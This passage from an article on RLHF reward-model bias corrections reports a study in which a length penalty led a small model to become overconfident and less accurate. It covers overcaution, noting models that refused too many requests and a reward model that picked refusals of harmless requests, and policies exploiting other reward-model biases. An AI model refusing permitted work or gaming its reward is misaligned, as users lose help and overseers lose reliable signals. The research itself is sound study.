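| Calibration after training | That long and short answers are equally good on average |
| Removing a direction | Which differences between answers should not affect the score |
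| Explicit criteria | Which behaviours to reward or penalize |

Most of the methods also need someone to name the bias. RRM and Crome do not, but they still need a definition of quality, and a mistake in that definition becomes a new bias. RRM, for example, would treat clear formatting as irrelevant even if readers valued it for good reason.

A correction is easiest to defend where an outside record exists. In demand forecasting, for example, a regression on past sales can show how far to shrink planners' increases. For sycophancy, the minimal penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived requires a way to detect when the user is wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on counterfactual pairs, assuming that adding a list or flattery always made an answer worse.

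For length, the assumptions can lead to different scores for the same answer. Suppose a 600-word answer is better than a 300-word one because it includes a necessary warning. Calibration after training subtracts the usual advantage of a 600-word answer, whether the extra words contain a warning or padding. Removing a direction built from padded and unpadded versions of the same answers should preserve more of the credit for the warning. Using reference items would preserve that credit only if the answer key counts the warning as necessary.

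Correcting one feature does not stop the others from influencing the score. Lamparth and colleagues found that a policy optimized for higher reward can exploit another bias instead.

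## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Removing one bias from the reward can change another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their main experiment, they penalized a small language model for writing long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and got more trivia questions wrong.

### The experiment

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with three billion parameters. The researchers trained it for 600 steps against a Skywork reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each prompt, the policy wrote four answers of at most 256 tokens, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers subtracted a penalty from every score:

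reward = reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

The penalty lowered an answer's score by four points for every extra 100 tokens at λ = 4, and by eight points at λ = 8. At λ = 0 there was no penalty, so training was ordinary RLHF. The researchers trained four models at each strength, with different random seeds.

They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which have no answer options. For each TriviaQA question, the model gave an answer and a probability that the answer was right.

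| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26 points | 25 points | 30 points | 41 points |
| Right answers abandoned when a user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

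The models without a penalty were trained with the same reward model, prompts and number of steps as the others. Their confidence and TriviaQA accuracy barely changed, so the penalty, not RLHF itself, caused the change in the other models. At λ = 8 the changes in accuracy, confidence and calibration were statistically significant, while at λ = 4 they were at or near the threshold of significance. Sycophancy (last row) showed no clear trend.

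Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Without the penalty, a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 72 percent of the time, counting ties as half. At λ = 8 this fell to 65 percent; chance would give 50 percent. Lowering all the confidence figures by a fixed amount would not fix this.

The damage varied a lot between runs. At λ = 8, the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 29 to 52 percent. With 1,000 questions, the choice of questions accounts for only about three points either way, so most of that range must come from differences between the four models.

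### Why accuracy matters more than confidence here

At λ = 8, the model's average confidence was only 4 points higher than without the penalty, while its accuracy was 15 points lower. "Overconfident" is therefore accurate but a little misleading, because most of the extra overconfidence came from wrong answers that the model stated about as confidently as before.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the rise in confidence by pointing out that hedges add words and that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. Dropping hedges therefore reduces the length penalty and tends to raise the reward model's score. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the model got more trivia questions wrong while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady.

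The researchers did not check whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident of two equally long answers from the trained policy, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also did not count refusals, although they think refusals are unlikely to have increased. It would also have been useful to apply an equally strong penalty to an unrelated feature, such as the share of words that begin with a vowel. If accuracy had fallen there too, the cause would have been the size of the penalty rather than its effect on length.

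This reward model has other preferences that a policy could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), who tested 17 suspicious features and found ten that the reward model favoured and an AI judge disliked. The ten included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. The audit did not measure confidence.

### An example with two correlated features

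The mathematics is easiest to follow in an invented example. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for each unit of length, 0.5 for each unit of confidence and 1 for each unit of real quality. Each feature follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The starting model's longer answers tend to hedge more, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.4. Longer answers are also somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

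Training moves the average of each feature according to its own reward and the rewards of the features that go with it. For confidence, the rule is

average confidence = s × (reward for confidence + correlation × reward for length)

where s is the optimization pressure. At a pressure of 2, this gives 2 × (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6. If a correction now removes the reward for length, the second term disappears and the average becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The same calculation for all three features gives:

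| | With the reward for length | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Confidence | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Quality | 2.3 | 2.0 | −0.3 |

The reward for confidence was 0.5 throughout. Before the correction, the push towards longer answers also increased hedging, which held confidence down. The correction removed that restraint, so confidence rose. Quality fell because the longer answers had been slightly better.

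Whether average confidence rises or falls depends on the sign of its correlation with length. If longer answers had sounded more confident, with a correlation of +0.4, average confidence would have fallen from 1.4 to 1.0. With no correlation, it would not have changed. Lamparth and colleagues often write that optimization pressure moves from the corrected feature to another one, but in their formulas a second bias grows only when its correlation with the first has the right sign.

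### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They look at the change in true quality, and at whether any unwanted feature other than the targeted one has changed:

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
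| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the main experiment at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, treating TriviaQA accuracy as true quality and confidence as the other unwanted feature.

Any change in another feature counts as substitution, even an improvement, so a length correction that also made a model less overconfident would be labeled only a "contaminated" success. A correction that made answers shorter can also be labeled "no effect", because the labels don't depend on the feature being corrected.

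Overcorrection has two possible causes, and developers can tell them apart by trying weaker versions of the same correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction is removing something that makes answers better, such as the useful detail in longer ones.

### Why a fixed set of test answers is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers that other models or people wrote in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

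Their proof uses one reward model and four different starting models. The reward model gives one point per unit of length, of a second unwanted feature (here confidence) and of quality, and the correction removes the points for length. The benchmark answers are the same in all four cases, and so are their scores before and after the correction and their true quality. Any statistic based on them must therefore come out the same. But the starting models differ in which features go together in their answers, so training takes them to different places. At a pressure of 1:

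| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(In the original proof, the correlation between length and the second feature is positive in cases B and C, so the second feature falls. Reversing its sign makes confidence rise and leaves the argument intact.)

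Rankings also don't capture the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the order of the answers unchanged, but the policy responds as if the optimization pressure had doubled. A correction usually changes the spread of the scores as well as their order, and a benchmark that counts only correct rankings won't measure the change in spread.

The theorem applies only when the benchmark answers come from somewhere other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model and the developer knows the pressure, the developer can estimate the result of training with the reweighting formula that Shapira and colleagues use for sycophancy. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy mostly writes answers that the starting model almost never wrote.

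Benchmark accuracy is still a useful but imperfect guide to which reward model will work better. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Xueru Wen, Jie Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error and then optimized a policy against each. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results under best-of-N selection and 0.61 after reinforcement learning.

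### Testing the trained policy

Developers can tell the outcomes apart by comparing answers from the two trained policies on true quality and every unwanted feature they care about. This comparison is provably sufficient because those measurements define the outcomes. Developers can use best-of-N selection instead of a full training run.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families. They also advise developers to report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction.

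Measuring true quality is the hard part because it requires an answer key or a judge who does not share the reward model's biases. The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. If the researchers had tested only MMLU, they would have found no loss of quality. A policy can also change in a way that nobody thought to measure, so finding no substitution supports only the claim that none occurred among the measured features.

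### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on correcting biased rewards. None reported enough of it to establish a clean success:

- Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran themselves.
- Twelve reported that the trained or selected answers improved, but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
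- Thirteen did not isolate the effect of the correction on the quality of a policy's answers.

No work measured confidence in the policy's answers, although a length correction seems likely to affect it. The paper on Crome was one of the few to measure anything besides length. Best-of-N selection picked refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often with Crome's reward model than with the ordinary one.

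Some attempts to correct for length made models perform substantially worse. In a test by Bu and colleagues (2025), balancing the training data by length produced a policy that won 25 percent of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF policy and lost 45 percent. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the model before RLHF. Their own method, which keeps some reward for length where the prompt calls for it, won 37 percent and lost 28 percent. When Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to direct preference optimization, their model's win rate on summaries fell from about 56 to 45 percent in one setting.

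A paper's failure to rule out substitution is not evidence that it happened, and most of the surveyed papers came out before anyone had proposed this standard. Students still preferred ODIN's chatbots to ordinary ones when their responses were similar in length, but there was no check on whether ODIN's chatbots had also become more confident or more sycophantic.

### Two length corrections on five reward models

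The researchers also tested Huang and colleagues' calibration and the method from *One Bias After Another*, which removes the length direction, under best-of-64 selection. The results differed greatly between the five reward models, though the averages don't show this.

The first three columns of figures give the correlation between score and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval question. The last two show how often an AI judge preferred the answers selected with the correction to those selected without it, adjusting for length; 50 percent means no difference.

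| Reward model | No correction | Calibration | Direction removed | Wins, calibration | Wins, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

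The calibration turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. On mathematics problems it left all five models favouring longer answers, and accuracy with the AllenAI model fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. A correction that looks neutral on average can still be biased towards shorter answers on some kinds of question and longer answers on others.

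Removing the direction did better overall, but it also produced the largest loss in the table. For the AllenAI model, it brought the correlation with length close to zero, but the selected answers won only 46.2 percent of comparisons, a loss that a developer could not have detected from the length figures.

These differences are mostly small, and the judge's adjustment for length is imperfect. Three of the researchers had also helped develop the second method, and the team ran the calibration at its standard strength without tuning it for each model. They measured no other unwanted features in this test, so they cannot tell whether the losses came from overcorrection or substitution.

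### How far the result extends

The main experiment used one small policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A larger model might shorten its answers without losing accuracy. The side effect may also differ between setups. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters with a similar length penalty. Those models became too cautious and refused too many requests, which is almost the opposite of overconfidence.

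Averages can also hide a change. If a model became surer on hard questions and less sure on easy ones, its average confidence could stay the same, and the classification would show no change.

The theory also predicts substitution only where features are correlated, and such correlations can be hard to establish. The researchers examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to have behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. By the formula above, removing a reward for length should then make such endorsements more common. But when the researchers measured sycophancy by whether the model sided with the poster in a separate verdict, they found no reliable link with length. In an earlier abstract, Lamparth and colleagues described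 a correlation between length and sycophancy that reversed direction depending on whether people or AI judged the answers. The revised paper no longer includes that claim.

A separate set of experiments found milder side effects. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training two other small models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, on mathematics with a penalty for long reasoning. The models took some shortcuts, but the researchers found nothing they considered too concerning. On MMLU questions with hints inserted, the models' written reasoning became more faithful. The penalty applied to reasoning rather than to answers to general requests, so this was not a replication, but the results suggest that the harm from a length penalty depends on what the model is learning to do.
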